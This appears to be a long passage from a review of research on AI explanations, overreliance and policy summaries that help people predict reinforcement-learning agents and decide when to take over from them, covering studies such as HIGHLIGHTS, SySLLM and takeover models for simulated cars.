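If an explanation is hard to check, people may reasonably decide not to. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that earlier experiments found no reduction in overreliance because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone answering a reading-comprehension question has to read the passage anyway, and following the AI's explanation takes effort too.

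An invented example shows how this can work. An AI is right 84% of the time. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The person can always solve the problem if she makes the effort, and checking the explanation always reveals whether the AI is wrong, in which case she then solves the problem herself. Her average score depends on what solving and checking cost:

| | Accept without checking | Solve it herself | Check the explanation |
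|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task (solving costs 0.1, checking 0.1) | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Hard task, explanation hard to check (0.5 and 0.5) | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Hard task, explanation easy to check (0.5 and 0.1) | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

On the easy task, she does best to solve the problem herself, so an explanation makes no difference. On the hard task with a difficult explanation, she does best to accept the AI's answer without checking it, even though she knows it is sometimes wrong. The explanation is worth using only in the last row, where it eliminates overreliance.

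Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this reasoning in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, explanations reduced this overreliance, and they reduced it more when they were easier to understand. Overreliance also fell when people could earn more for a correct answer. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder tasks.

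The maze studies show that explanations don't always make people too trusting. But mazes are unusually easy to check, because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it reaches the exit. Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI, but not whether its answer is right. Bansal and colleagues analysed about 330 comments from people who had seen explanations, and only 17 of those people said they had used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Almost none did so on the law-school questions, where checking took the most work.

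### Comparing seven kinds of explanation

Explanations do not always increase agreement with the AI either. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gave 286 people either one of seven kinds of explanation or none. Participants answered 14 multiple-choice questions about the preferences and decisions of imaginary people. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question, and five of its suggestions were wrong. The explanations included decision trees, similar past cases, lists of important features and *counterfactuals*, which describe how the scenario would have to change for the agent's second choice to be right.

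Silva and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in accuracy, in how often people accepted right or wrong suggestions, in trust or in time taken. With about 36 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences. The results therefore don't contradict the increase in overreliance that Bansal and colleagues observed, but they also don't support the idea that choosing the right explanation format solves the problem.

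The groups did differ in how explainable they found the agent. On a questionnaire scored out of 210, counterfactuals averaged 177 and a table of probabilities for each answer averaged 145, significantly lower than every other kind of explanation. Yet in the study by Bansal and colleagues, a single confidence percentage helped people as much as any explanation did. Explainability ratings are evidently a poor guide to what helps people decide.

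The paper nevertheless concludes that explainability improves performance, because people who rated the agent as more explainable also answered more questions correctly. The correlation was 0.15, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation in ranked scores. Causation may also run the other way, since people who found the questions easy could have rated the agent's explainability more generously.

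Two features of the design limit what the experiment can show about understanding an agent. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so none described a real system. They also told participants that a different agent was answering each question, so participants had no reason to build a mental model of any one agent.

### What the pooled studies show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that averages 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect.

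Explanations made little difference to either comparison:

| | With explanations (142 results) | Without explanations (228 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.62 | +0.65 |
| Compared with the better of person and AI | −0.25 | −0.21 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. Their evidence counts against a general benefit from explanations, but it is weaker evidence about any particular kind, because the analysis recorded only whether an experiment included an explanation. The analysis also compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have used harder tasks or weaker AIs. The researchers had too few studies to test whether explanations help under specific conditions, such as when they are easy to check.

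Relative skill mattered much more. People and AI together did better than either alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One experiment in the analysis used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, explanations of the AI's advice may be least useful to people who are bad at the task, who need the advice most.

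A newer meta-analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, such as language models. It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and again found that people with an AI did better than people alone, this time by 0.53. Only 171 of the results allowed a comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In those, the combination was still worse, by 0.35, even with more capable AI.

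Unlike the earlier analysis, this one found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. It reports no such link for gains over the better of the person and the AI. This pattern would fit if explanations mainly persuade people to accept advice from an AI that is better than they are, though studies with explanations may also have differed in other ways. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

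### From single recommendations to agents

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations of individual recommendations that were unrelated to each other, and the person made every final decision. They found that a plausible argument for a bad choice can persuade people to accept it, and this finding is the most likely to carry over to an agent that acts over many steps. For example, a coding agent's reason for a planned edit may convince a supervisor even if the agent has chosen the wrong file.

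A confidence figure may be less useful for supervising an agent than for judging single recommendations. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time at each step, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. It will complete a 50-step task only about 60% of the time. Seeing "99%" at every step doesn't tell a supervisor that the task has about a 40% chance of failing, or when to step in.

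The participants also had an easier job than someone supervising an agent. They never had to notice that a decision was due or anticipate the AI's next move, and a mistake on one review did not affect the next. A supervisor may have to act before the agent does, and an explanation of the agent's latest decision would then come too late.

A global explanation can help people spot a model's flaws in advance. Bansal and colleagues mention a model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia. When doctors could inspect the whole model, they noticed that it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk, and suspected that it had learned a misleading pattern. They could then be wary of its prediction for every later patient with asthma. If they had seen only explanations of individual predictions, they might not have discovered the problem until such a patient arrived, and might have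 missed it even then.

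## Predicting an agent from selected examples of its behaviour

The doctors who noticed the asthma problem could inspect the whole pneumonia model. An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually encounters far too many situations for people to review everything it does, and most of what it does is uneventful. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Amir and Amir wrote a program that selects a few short clips of an agent's behaviour, much as sports scouts compile highlights of a player's games.

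### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

The program scores each state by its *importance*, which it calculates from the agent's action-values:

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

A state is important if the wrong action there would cost the agent a lot of future reward. Missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay, so the moment before the exit scores highly. A turn in a city scores low if the next turn leads to a similar arrival time. The program then builds the summary as follows:

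1. It runs the agent in simulation and calculates the importance of each state the agent reaches.
2. It keeps a short list of the most important states so far. Once the list is full, a new state gets in only by scoring higher than the lowest-scoring state on the list, which it replaces.
3. It saves the steps before and after each chosen state as a clip, so that viewers can see how the agent got there and what happened next.
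4. After choosing a state, it waits a set number of steps before considering another, which keeps the clips from overlapping.

Amir and Amir made each summary from 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man. Each summary had five 40-step clips, and each clip ended 10 steps after an important state.

Five clips chosen this way might all show nearly the same narrow escape. Amir and Amir therefore made a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and replaces the old state if the new one is more important. A less important clip can stay because it shows something different.

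### What the importance score misses

The formula affects which moments a viewer sees. In the invented example below, an automated car has four possible actions, and the numbers are its estimates of each action's value.

| Situation | Keep going | Brake | Move left | Move right | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 50 | 48 | 49 | 49 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
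| Another car alongside on the right | 50 | 48 | 46 | −40 | 90 | 2 | 24 |
| Stopped lorry ahead, cars on both sides | −40 | 40 | −40 | −40 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Stopped lorry ahead that the car has not recognised | 50 | 48 | 49 | 49 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

HIGHLIGHTS subtracts the value of the worst action from that of the best, so it would rank the car alongside first, even though three of the four actions there are fine. *I Don't Think So* (2021), which compares pairs of agents, uses a version by Huber and colleagues that subtracts the second-best value instead. *Why?* (2021), which presents a visual tool for exploring an agent's policy, compares the best action with a randomly chosen one. These last two formulas rank the recognised lorry first, because only braking avoids a crash there. Similarly, *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a *critical state*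 as a state where one action is worth much more than the others.

None of the formulas would pick out the unrecognised lorry, because the car's estimates would be the same as on an empty road. This is a serious weakness for supervision, since an agent most needs human help when it fails to detect that it is in trouble. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may not recognise the states people would consider important, and they suggest combining the estimates of several agents. *Interestingness Elements* adds that clips with the largest gaps in value tend to show the agent performing at its best.

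Important states can also be uninformative. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the important states in a food-eating task, set in a small version of Pac-Man, were those right next to the food. Eating the food is obviously the right move there, so a viewer learns little from seeing the agent do it.

### Choosing the better agent

Amir and Amir tested whether their clips helped people tell good agents from bad ones. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

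The odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the agent's play. They were about 2.4 times as high as with random clips, though this advantage was statistically clear only for the middle and best agents. Opening clips were misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on.

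In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than the original HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents. Participants often mentioned that the weakest agent's summary showed it being caught by a ghost. Their confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy, as they chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident.

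Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, describe a similar 2018 experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which people who saw what a self-driving car did in critical states were better at picking the superior of two policies. Tambwekar and Gombolay point out that the experiment did not test whether people could predict the car's actions. Amir and Amir did not test this either, and left both prediction and collaboration to future work.

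Picking a better agent improves results. The best Ms. Pac-Man agent scores about 1,100 points more per game than the middle one. But a supervisor often has only one agent and needs to know when it will fail.

### Choosing examples that teach the whole policy

Another way to summarize an agent's behaviour is to choose the examples from which a simulated learner can best work out what the agent would do in all other situations. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) tried this with two kinds of learner in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. One finds a similar example and copies the action. The other uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the agent's goal from the examples, then plans how to reach it.

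For the imitator, the program adds examples one at a time, choosing the one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions elsewhere. For the learner that infers goals, it picks examples that rule out as many mistaken ideas of the goal as possible. The learners generally did badly with each other's examples. In a grid of coloured tiles, the goal-inferring learner predicted 91% of the remaining actions from examples chosen for it, but only 20% from examples chosen for the imitator.

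Lage and colleagues then asked 147 people to study a summary and predict nine of the agent's actions. Some saw an agent that chose drug treatments in a simulation of HIV, with the disease and drug names disguised. Others saw an agent that moved around the coloured grid.

| Share of actions predicted correctly | HIV treatment | Coloured grid |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 20% |
| People with examples chosen for imitation | 45% | 38% |
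| People with examples chosen for inferring goals | 33% | 37% |
| Simulated learners with matching examples | 67% to 78% | 78% to 100% |

On the HIV task, 78% of people reported comparing each new patient with similar ones in the summary, which explains why the examples chosen for imitation worked better. On the grid, the choice of examples made no difference, but the 20 people who described inferring the agent's goal got 66% right, while the 11 who described comparing examples got 27%. Some people thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that only the tile colours mattered to it.

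People evidently learned something from the summaries, but every group got more than half of its predictions wrong. The agent would often surprise a supervisor who relied on such predictions. Every group in the study saw a summary, so random guessing is the only baseline.

### Showing the rule as a tree, text or program

Examples leave people to work out the agent's policy for themselves. Tambwekar and Gombolay instead showed 231 people the full policy of a simulated car on a three-lane motorway. The policy was a small decision tree, a chart in which the answers to a few questions lead to an action. Participants saw it as the tree, a paragraph of text, simpler text with a clearer layout, or a short program, all containing the same information.

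Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then saw four short clips and, for each, chose what the car would do next from five options, such as moving right and speeding up. Afterwards they answered the same four questions with the explanation.

When they had the explanation, people given the tree answered an estimated 1.3 more questions correctly than those given the simplified text, and 1.1 more than those given the plain paragraph. Yet people rated the simplified text more useful than the tree. The program also produced a bigger improvement than the simplified text on a score that took confidence into account, but people found it the hardest format to use. A designer who relied on ratings would have picked a format with which people predicted the car's behaviour less accurately.

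The tree may have worked well because people could follow one branch and ignore the rest. They also had time to do so, which a driver at speed would not. The policy itself was a small tree, but Tambwekar and Gombolay note that a tree fitted to a more complicated agent may only approximate what the agent does.

Anderson and colleagues (2020) studied people's mental models of an agent in a strategy game. According to Tambwekar and Gombolay, the researchers assessed how accurate these models were and what information people used to make predictions. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) cite the study in *SySLLM* among experiments in which people still struggled to form accurate mental models of agents.

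### Summaries written by a language model

Admoni and colleagues tried to spare people the work of interpreting clips. Their method, SySLLM, turns 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour into written descriptions of what the agent observed and did. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, then summarises the patterns. One summary described an agent that looked for a key to unlock a door, and included the correct observation that the agent reacted only to nearby objects.

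Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The language model's summaries covered about 81% of the students' points, and the students endorsed about 82% of the model's points. Some of the points they didn't endorse appeared to be made up, such as a claim that one agent frequently checked for walls.

In a study with 192 people, 75.5% thought text summaries were better than HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. Participants read or watched a summary and then picked the matching agent from three videos, for an efficient agent, a short-sighted one and one that acted at random. They did better than chance with both formats, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats for any of the three agents. But for the short-sighted agent, people who had read the text were more confident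 than people who had watched the clips.

Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. But the language model's only input was a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons in the text were interpretations of that record. A supervisor who believed a plausible but wrong reason could misjudge what the agent would do in a new setting.

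### Summaries of several agents

Clips are even harder to interpret when several agents work together, since a viewer has to follow who does what and in which order. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise the behaviour of a team of robots that each act on their own limited view. Their program lists the tasks each robot completed, in order, and merges the lists into one chart. An arrow between two tasks means one came before the other. The chart doesn't specify an order where it can't be determined from the records.

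They compared this with showing a separate chart for each robot. In a search-and-rescue simulation with nine robots and seven tasks, the separate charts contained 534 boxes in total and the merged chart had 8. (The separate charts covered 100 runs of the simulation and the merged chart covered one.)

Twenty people answered questions such as whether one task always had to come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate charts, but rated the new summaries higher only for completeness.

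A second study, with 21 people, tested answers to questions about when robots do a task, why they don't, and what they do next. People predicted the robots' behaviour much better with the new method, which distinguishes conditions that must hold from those that may need to hold. The comparison method left out the uncertain conditions, so its users lacked some of the information they needed. Participants in both studies answered questions about the robots but did not work with them.

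### Showing what an update changed

An update can make an agent worse in places where people have learned to trust it, as the assembly-line example showed. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether side-by-side demonstrations help people notice such changes. In their game, an agent collected coloured balls and tried to avoid lava. In each of five rounds, 280 participants watched the agent and corrected its mistakes. The system then proposed the new policy that best matched the corrections from a ready-made set.

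One group saw the old and new policies play the board on which the participants had given feedback. A second group saw the policies play a random board, and a third saw them play the board where the two policies' scores differed most. All three groups could reject the new policy. A control group saw no demonstration and had to accept it.

When an update made the agent worse across the full set of 18 boards, people who saw the board with the biggest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the original board. The original board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board. But an agent that improves there may still do worse on other boards, and people who saw only the original had little chance of noticing this.

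The choices affected how well the final agent scored. Its average score was 9.77 for people who saw the biggest difference, 9.02 for those who saw a random board and 8.11 for the control group. The random-board group is the fairer comparison, because the control group could not reject bad updates.

Finally, participants decided whether they or the agent should play a round for a bonus. Among those who had seen the biggest difference, participants who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves. This was not true in the other groups. This suggests that the demonstrations showing the biggest difference helped people rely on the agent appropriately, though satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the three kinds of demonstration.

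This method used the game's true scoring rule to find the most revealing board, but a system that knows the rule could reject the worse policy itself. When only the user knows what counts as a good result, designers need another way to choose the demonstration. *I Don't Think So* shows moments when two agents would act differently, which should be possible without knowing the user's preferences.

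### Does better prediction mean better teamwork?

None of these experiments had people act alongside an agent or take over from it while it was running. Inferring better teamwork from the results requires assuming that people who predict an agent better also work with it better.

The earlier example of supervision shows how that can go wrong. The agent handles 80 situations well and fails in 20, and a well-timed takeover raises the score from 0 to 8. Suppose two supervisors each predict the agent's action correctly in 80 of the 100 situations and take over only when they expect a failure.

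| | First supervisor | Second supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions in the 80 good situations | 80 | 64 |
| Correct predictions in the 20 bad situations | 0 | 16 |
| Prediction accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Team total | 800 | 928 |

The first supervisor always expects the agent to do something sensible, so she never intervenes and adds no points. The second wrongly predicts the agent's action in 16 good situations, but the action she expects is equally sensible, so she never takes over needlessly. She foresees most of the failures and adds 128 points. The two supervisors would score the same on a prediction test with questions drawn evenly from all situations.

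The test therefore needs to include enough questions about the agent's failures, and researchers should report results on these questions separately. Lage and colleagues chose their test situations so that each action was the right answer equally often. Tambwekar and Gombolay chose theirs to represent the car's different kinds of behaviour. Both are reasonable ways to test general understanding, but they don't show whether a person would intervene at the right time.

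Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should measure whether an explanation changes what people do, which they call its *actionability*. For debugging, they propose that besides predicting the agent's next action, people could identify its overall goal from a list, predict what it will try to achieve over the next few steps, or say what would have to change for it to act differently. Predicting the agent's short-term goals seems closest to what a teammate needs, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish what those goals truly are, so researchers may have to label them by hand. The paper proposes these tests but reports no experiments.

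Buçinca and colleagues warned in 2020 that both proxy tasks and people's own ratings can mislead researchers who evaluate explainable AI. These experiments support the warning about ratings. People preferred text to clips, although text did not make them measurably better at recognising agents, and they rated the decision tree below a format that helped them less. There is also evidence against relying on proxy tasks. Most people in the experiment by Stringham and colleagues got better at predicting a language model's failures, but similar lessons had not raised participants' exam scores in an earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues.

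Some researchers have since designed summaries for when a person takes over from the agent, and others have tested people's situation awareness while they work with it. These studies come closer to measuring what matters to a team.

Prediction tests can also undervalue explanations that would help a team. Gyevnar and Towers point out that when people are asked to predict the agent's next action, the explanation cannot reveal that action without giving away the answer. But a teammate may benefit most from being told the next action. In the block-finding game, the agent's messages included which room it was going to, so the other player could search somewhere else without having to predict anything.

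## Deciding when to take over from a simulated driver

Someone who can take the controls from an agent needs to know when it will drive badly. In *You just can't go around killing people*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) designed policy summaries for this purpose and tested them with 160 people and a simulated car that drove badly in one lane. People who saw a summary that their method rated highly were better at choosing when to take over than people who saw a poorly rated one. However, participants never drove the car, and no group went without a summary. An earlier version of the work was presented at two workshops as *Trust me on this* (2024).

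### A model of taking over

Menkes and colleagues start from a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning problem. It consists of the states, actions and rewards described earlier, the probability of starting in each state, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The researchers then add four things:

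- a termination cost c, which the team pays each time the human takes over
- a takeover length h, the number of steps for which she stays in control
- the human's policy, meaning how she drives when she is in control
- the agent's policy

At each step, the human looks at the current state and either lets the agent act or takes over for h steps. The agent's and the human's driving policies stay fixed, so the agent doesn't learn from takeovers and the human doesn't improve with practice. Neither policy has to be perfect, since the agent may have trained in a simulator that differs from the real road and the human may not see everything around her. Even if both drive perfectly by their own standards, the agent's rewards may not match what the human wants.

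Anyone who knew all these quantities could calculate the best takeover rule. Menkes and colleagues point out that methods for planning with multi-step actions already exist, but they leave the calculation to future work. The usual approach compares two totals. If V(s) is the average total the team can expect from state s when the human makes the best possible takeover decisions from then on, the totals are:

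Leaving the agent alone: average of [the agent's next reward + γ V(next state)]

Taking over: −c + average of [the human's discounted rewards over h steps + γ^h V(state after h steps)]

The human should take over when the second total is larger. She then has to keep driving for h steps, even if the agent would have recovered sooner. In the invented example below, an agent drives badly for 3 steps and then well again. In those 3 steps, it earns 0 points a step and the human would earn 10. Afterwards, it earns 10 a step and she would earn 8. Taking over deducts 2 points, and later rewards count in full.

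| Takeover length | Total if she takes over at the start | Total if she leaves the agent alone | Gain from taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| 10 steps | 84 | 70 | 14 |
| 20 steps | 164 | 170 | −6 |

A supervisor therefore needs to know where the agent's trouble will begin and how long it will last. She can't work this out without knowing the agent's policy, and Menkes and colleagues hope a summary of it will teach her enough to decide well when to take over.

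The model also assumes that she can take control instantly. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of takeover research, cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases. The average takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. A car at 108 km/h travels about 82 metres in 2.72 seconds. A driver has to act on what she expects the car to do a few seconds later, so she needs projection, the third level of situation awareness.

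### When the supervisor's mistrust builds up

Menkes and colleagues adapted their model from Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*. In the earlier model, the supervisor reacts to the agent's whole record. Each action adds a hidden cost to a running total, and the probability that she stops the agent at a given step is

1 / (1 + e^−(total cost − b))

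where b determines how likely she is to stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. Suppose b is 4 and each abrupt lane change adds 1 to the total. The probability of a stop at each step is then about 2% before any abrupt lane changes, 12% after two and 50% after four. Costs can also be negative, so good driving can make up for earlier mistakes.

In this model the agent adapts to the human. When the supervisor stops a run, the agent earns nothing more from it, so the agent learns what the supervisor dislikes and changes its behaviour. In the model of Menkes and colleagues, the agent's policy stays the same and the human has to learn about it.

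Tennenholtz and colleagues tried their training method in a game called Backseat Driver, in which the agent earns rewards for overtaking other cars on a five-lane road. Five people watched agents of varying quality and stopped them in situations of "continual discomfort", which produced 512 examples. The researchers trained a model to imitate these stops and used it as the supervisor. Agents that learned from the stops earned an average reward of 8.3, compared with 4.9 for agents trained in the ordinary way. No people supervised the trained agents. An agent that learns this way may also fail to avoid dangers that its supervisors don't notice.

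People seem to react to an agent's past behavior. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tended to take over after progress had stalled, and argue that models based only on the current state and action represent people poorly. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model of interventions, which uses only the current state, leaves out people who wait for a robot to make a recoverable failure before taking over.

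The totals above describe when a person should take over, whereas accumulated mistrust describes when she is likely to. She may not take over when she should if a dangerous situation follows a long stretch of good driving, because she has no bad experience to prompt her. A summary could help by showing her the failure beforehand.

### Why an accurate summary may not help

A summary can represent an agent's behaviour accurately and still be useless for deciding when to take over. Lage and colleagues chose examples that let a learner predict the agent's actions in as many other situations as possible. Menkes and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to common situations in which nothing is at stake. Their example is an automated car that occasionally changes lanes for no good reason when no other vehicles are nearby. This affects neither safety nor the length of the journey, so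 the driver doesn't need to intervene.

Suppose a car does 95% of its driving on open roads and 5% in dense traffic, where it brakes too late. A summary that taught someone to predict every lane change on open roads, but nothing about traffic, would let her predict the car's actions correctly at least 95% of the time without helping her prevent any collisions. If the summary covered only the late braking, she would predict far fewer of the car's actions, but she would know when to take over.

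HIGHLIGHTS avoids this problem by selecting states in which a wrong action would have serious consequences. But the agent may handle some of these states well, and a supervisor mainly needs to see the ones it handles badly.

### Three ways to score a summary

Menkes and colleagues proposed three formulas for scoring candidate summaries of an agent's behavior. A summary is a small set of episodes, each one run of the agent through its environment, chosen from a large collection of recordings. Each formula estimates how much a program could learn about the agent from the summary alone.

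The first two scores use action-values. The researchers did not assume they could read these from the agent, so they trained several neural networks to estimate them from all the recorded episodes. For each candidate summary, they trained another group of networks on only its episodes. In the formulas, Q stands for the estimates from the full recordings and Q̂ for those from the summary. The researchers compared the two on the first state and action, s₀ and a₀, of episodes they had set aside.

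**Score 1: reducing uncertainty**

average of [variance of Q̂(s₀, a₀) ÷ variance of Q(s₀, a₀)]

The variance measures how much the networks in a group disagree. The researchers expected the networks to disagree most in complicated situations, so a summary that included such situations should make the second group agree more, giving a lower (better) score.

The division partly works against this aim. Suppose a summary reduces the variance of Q̂ by 4. The ratio falls by 4 if the variance of Q is 1, as it might be in a simple situation, but by only 0.5 if the variance of Q is 8, as it might be in a complicated one. Networks can also agree with each other and still be wrong.

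**Score 2: reconstructing the action-values**

average of [(mean of Q(s₀, a₀) − mean of Q̂(s₀, a₀))²]

This score measures how much estimates based on the summary differ from those based on the full recordings, so lower is again better. But an action-value shows only how well the agent is likely to do. It may be low because the agent drives badly or because the traffic is difficult for any driver, and only the first is a reason for the human to take over.

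**Score 3: predicting the agent's actions**

average of log P(a | s)

For this score, the researchers trained a classifier on the summary to predict the agent's action a in each state s. P(a | s) is the probability the classifier gave to the action the agent took in episodes set aside for testing. Higher scores are better, and a perfect score is zero. Menkes and colleagues thought this might be closest to how a person learns from a summary, by imitation. The experiment by Lage and colleagues gives this mixed support, because imitation suited one of its two tasks but not the other.

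The third score also averages over everything the agent does, so it has the same weakness as the criterion in the open-road example. But it penalises a summary heavily when the classifier gives a very low probability to what the agent did, because the natural logarithm of 90% is about −0.1, while that of 1% is about −4.6. Whether this penalty gets a failure into the summary depends on how common the failure is.

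The comparison below uses invented numbers. When the summary leaves out the agent's failures, the classifier assigns the agent's action a probability of 90% in ordinary states but only 1% in states where the agent fails. Including the failures leaves less room for ordinary driving, so the probability is 85% in both kinds of state.

| Share of states in which the agent fails | Score without the failures | Score with the failures | Better-scoring summary |
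|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1.230 | −0.163 | The one that shows them |
| 1% | −0.150 | −0.163 | The one that omits them |

None of the three scores depends on the drawbacks of a takeover, its length or the human's driving ability. Two supervisors with very different skills would therefore get the same summary, although they should take over in different situations.

Testing every possible summary would take too long, because there are more than 8 trillion ways to choose five episodes from 1,000 recorded ones. The researchers used a *genetic algorithm*, which starts with random sets of episodes. In each of many rounds, it keeps some high-scoring sets, makes new ones by mixing episodes from two good sets, and adds more random sets. The scores improved over the rounds, but this shows only that the search worked. People had to judge whether the high-scoring summaries were useful.

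### Two studies with people

Menkes and colleagues first ran a pilot study with a proxy task. Participants saw a summary with a high, medium or low score and had to pick out the agent it showed from others that drove very differently. Collisions dominated their impressions, so if the summary contained a crash, they tended to match it with other scenes with crashes, regardless of the cars' speeds and lane changes.

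That habit could mislead a supervisor. One car may crash because it drives too fast and another because it changes lanes without enough room, and she would need to take over at different moments to prevent each crash. The researchers concluded that they might need to combine their scores with other rules for choosing episodes. They also noticed that participants had different ideas of how a human should drive, which would affect when each thought the agent needed correcting.

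The main study had 160 participants and used summaries chosen with the third score. The agent controlled a car on a simulated four-lane motorway. In three lanes it followed a well-trained policy, but in the leftmost lane it followed a crude one that always took the same action, either speeding up or slowing down. Participants watched five episodes from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary. The researchers chose five partly because pilot participants found seven too long.

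Participants then answered ten questions. Each question showed two scenes of the agent driving that paused after a while, and participants chose the scene in which they would take over. In five questions, one scene paused just as the agent was about to act badly. The other five had no clear right answer, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

People who had seen the high-scoring summary did better on the five scored questions and more often recognised that driving in the left lane called for intervention. If the two kinds of summary were equally useful, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (p = 0.02). If the groups were the same size and the researchers used a standard two-sided test, the difference was about 0.37 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.31. That is roughly 0.4 of a question out of five if answers varied about as much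 as coin tosses.

The result is encouraging evidence that the choice of episodes matters. It doesn't show that a good summary is better than none, because the low-scoring summary may have misled people. Its five episodes had little or no driving in the left lane, which could have convinced people that the car was reliable everywhere. With a third group that saw no summary, the researchers could have tested whether the good summary helped, the low-scoring one did harm, or both.

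The questions were also easier than real supervision in one respect, because a participant always had to choose one of two scenes. She could not take over needlessly in both or miss the problem by taking over in neither. The suspicious supervisor in the earlier worked example lowered the team's total with needless takeovers, but she could have answered every question correctly as long as she found the bad scene more worrying than the good one.

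Participants did not have to choose the moment either, since the researchers had already chosen where to pause the scene. Nobody took control, so the study could not measure the driving reward minus the penalty for takeovers, which the model is meant to maximise.

The fault was also unusually simple and suited the third score. If the car spent about a quarter of its time in the leftmost of the four lanes, failures were common enough for the score to favour showing them. Other faults occur only when several conditions are met at once. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a simulated car that drives normally until it is in a particular lane and above another car on the screen, then goes out of control. Thirteen graduate students with some training in AI had the task of finding the trigger. Five short episodes might show such a car crashing without revealing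 the trigger.

Menkes and colleagues left the other two scores and more realistic experiments to future work. Hallak and Amir have since worked with Admoni and colleagues on written policy summaries, in *From Actions to Words*.

### Drivers who had to notice the failure themselves

Experiments on automated driving provide some of the missing comparisons. In *Should I take over?* (2019), Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues had 28 participants sit in a driving simulator, watch videos of an automated car in city traffic, and press a button when they felt that the car could no longer cope. One group had read a description of what the car could do and where its limits were, while the other had received no description.

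The description did not appear to help people decide correctly, and their mental models did not seem to change enough. This is a little surprising because the researchers had used the same description to determine which videos required a takeover. The text contained everything participants needed, but they had to remember it and recognise when it applied. However, with about 14 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

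Drivers may also have too little time to apply what they know. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, asked 315 people to rate how good or bad it would be to follow or reject an automated car's suggestions, for example about avoiding a collision. They weighted these ratings by the car's accuracy to calculate the best choice in each situation, then compared those choices with what drivers did in two simulator experiments with 54 people each. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds, they chose nearly as well as their ratings allowed. With less time, they made simple, cautious choices, such as avoiding a collision whatever the car suggested. An explanation that arrives in the last three seconds may therefore make little difference.

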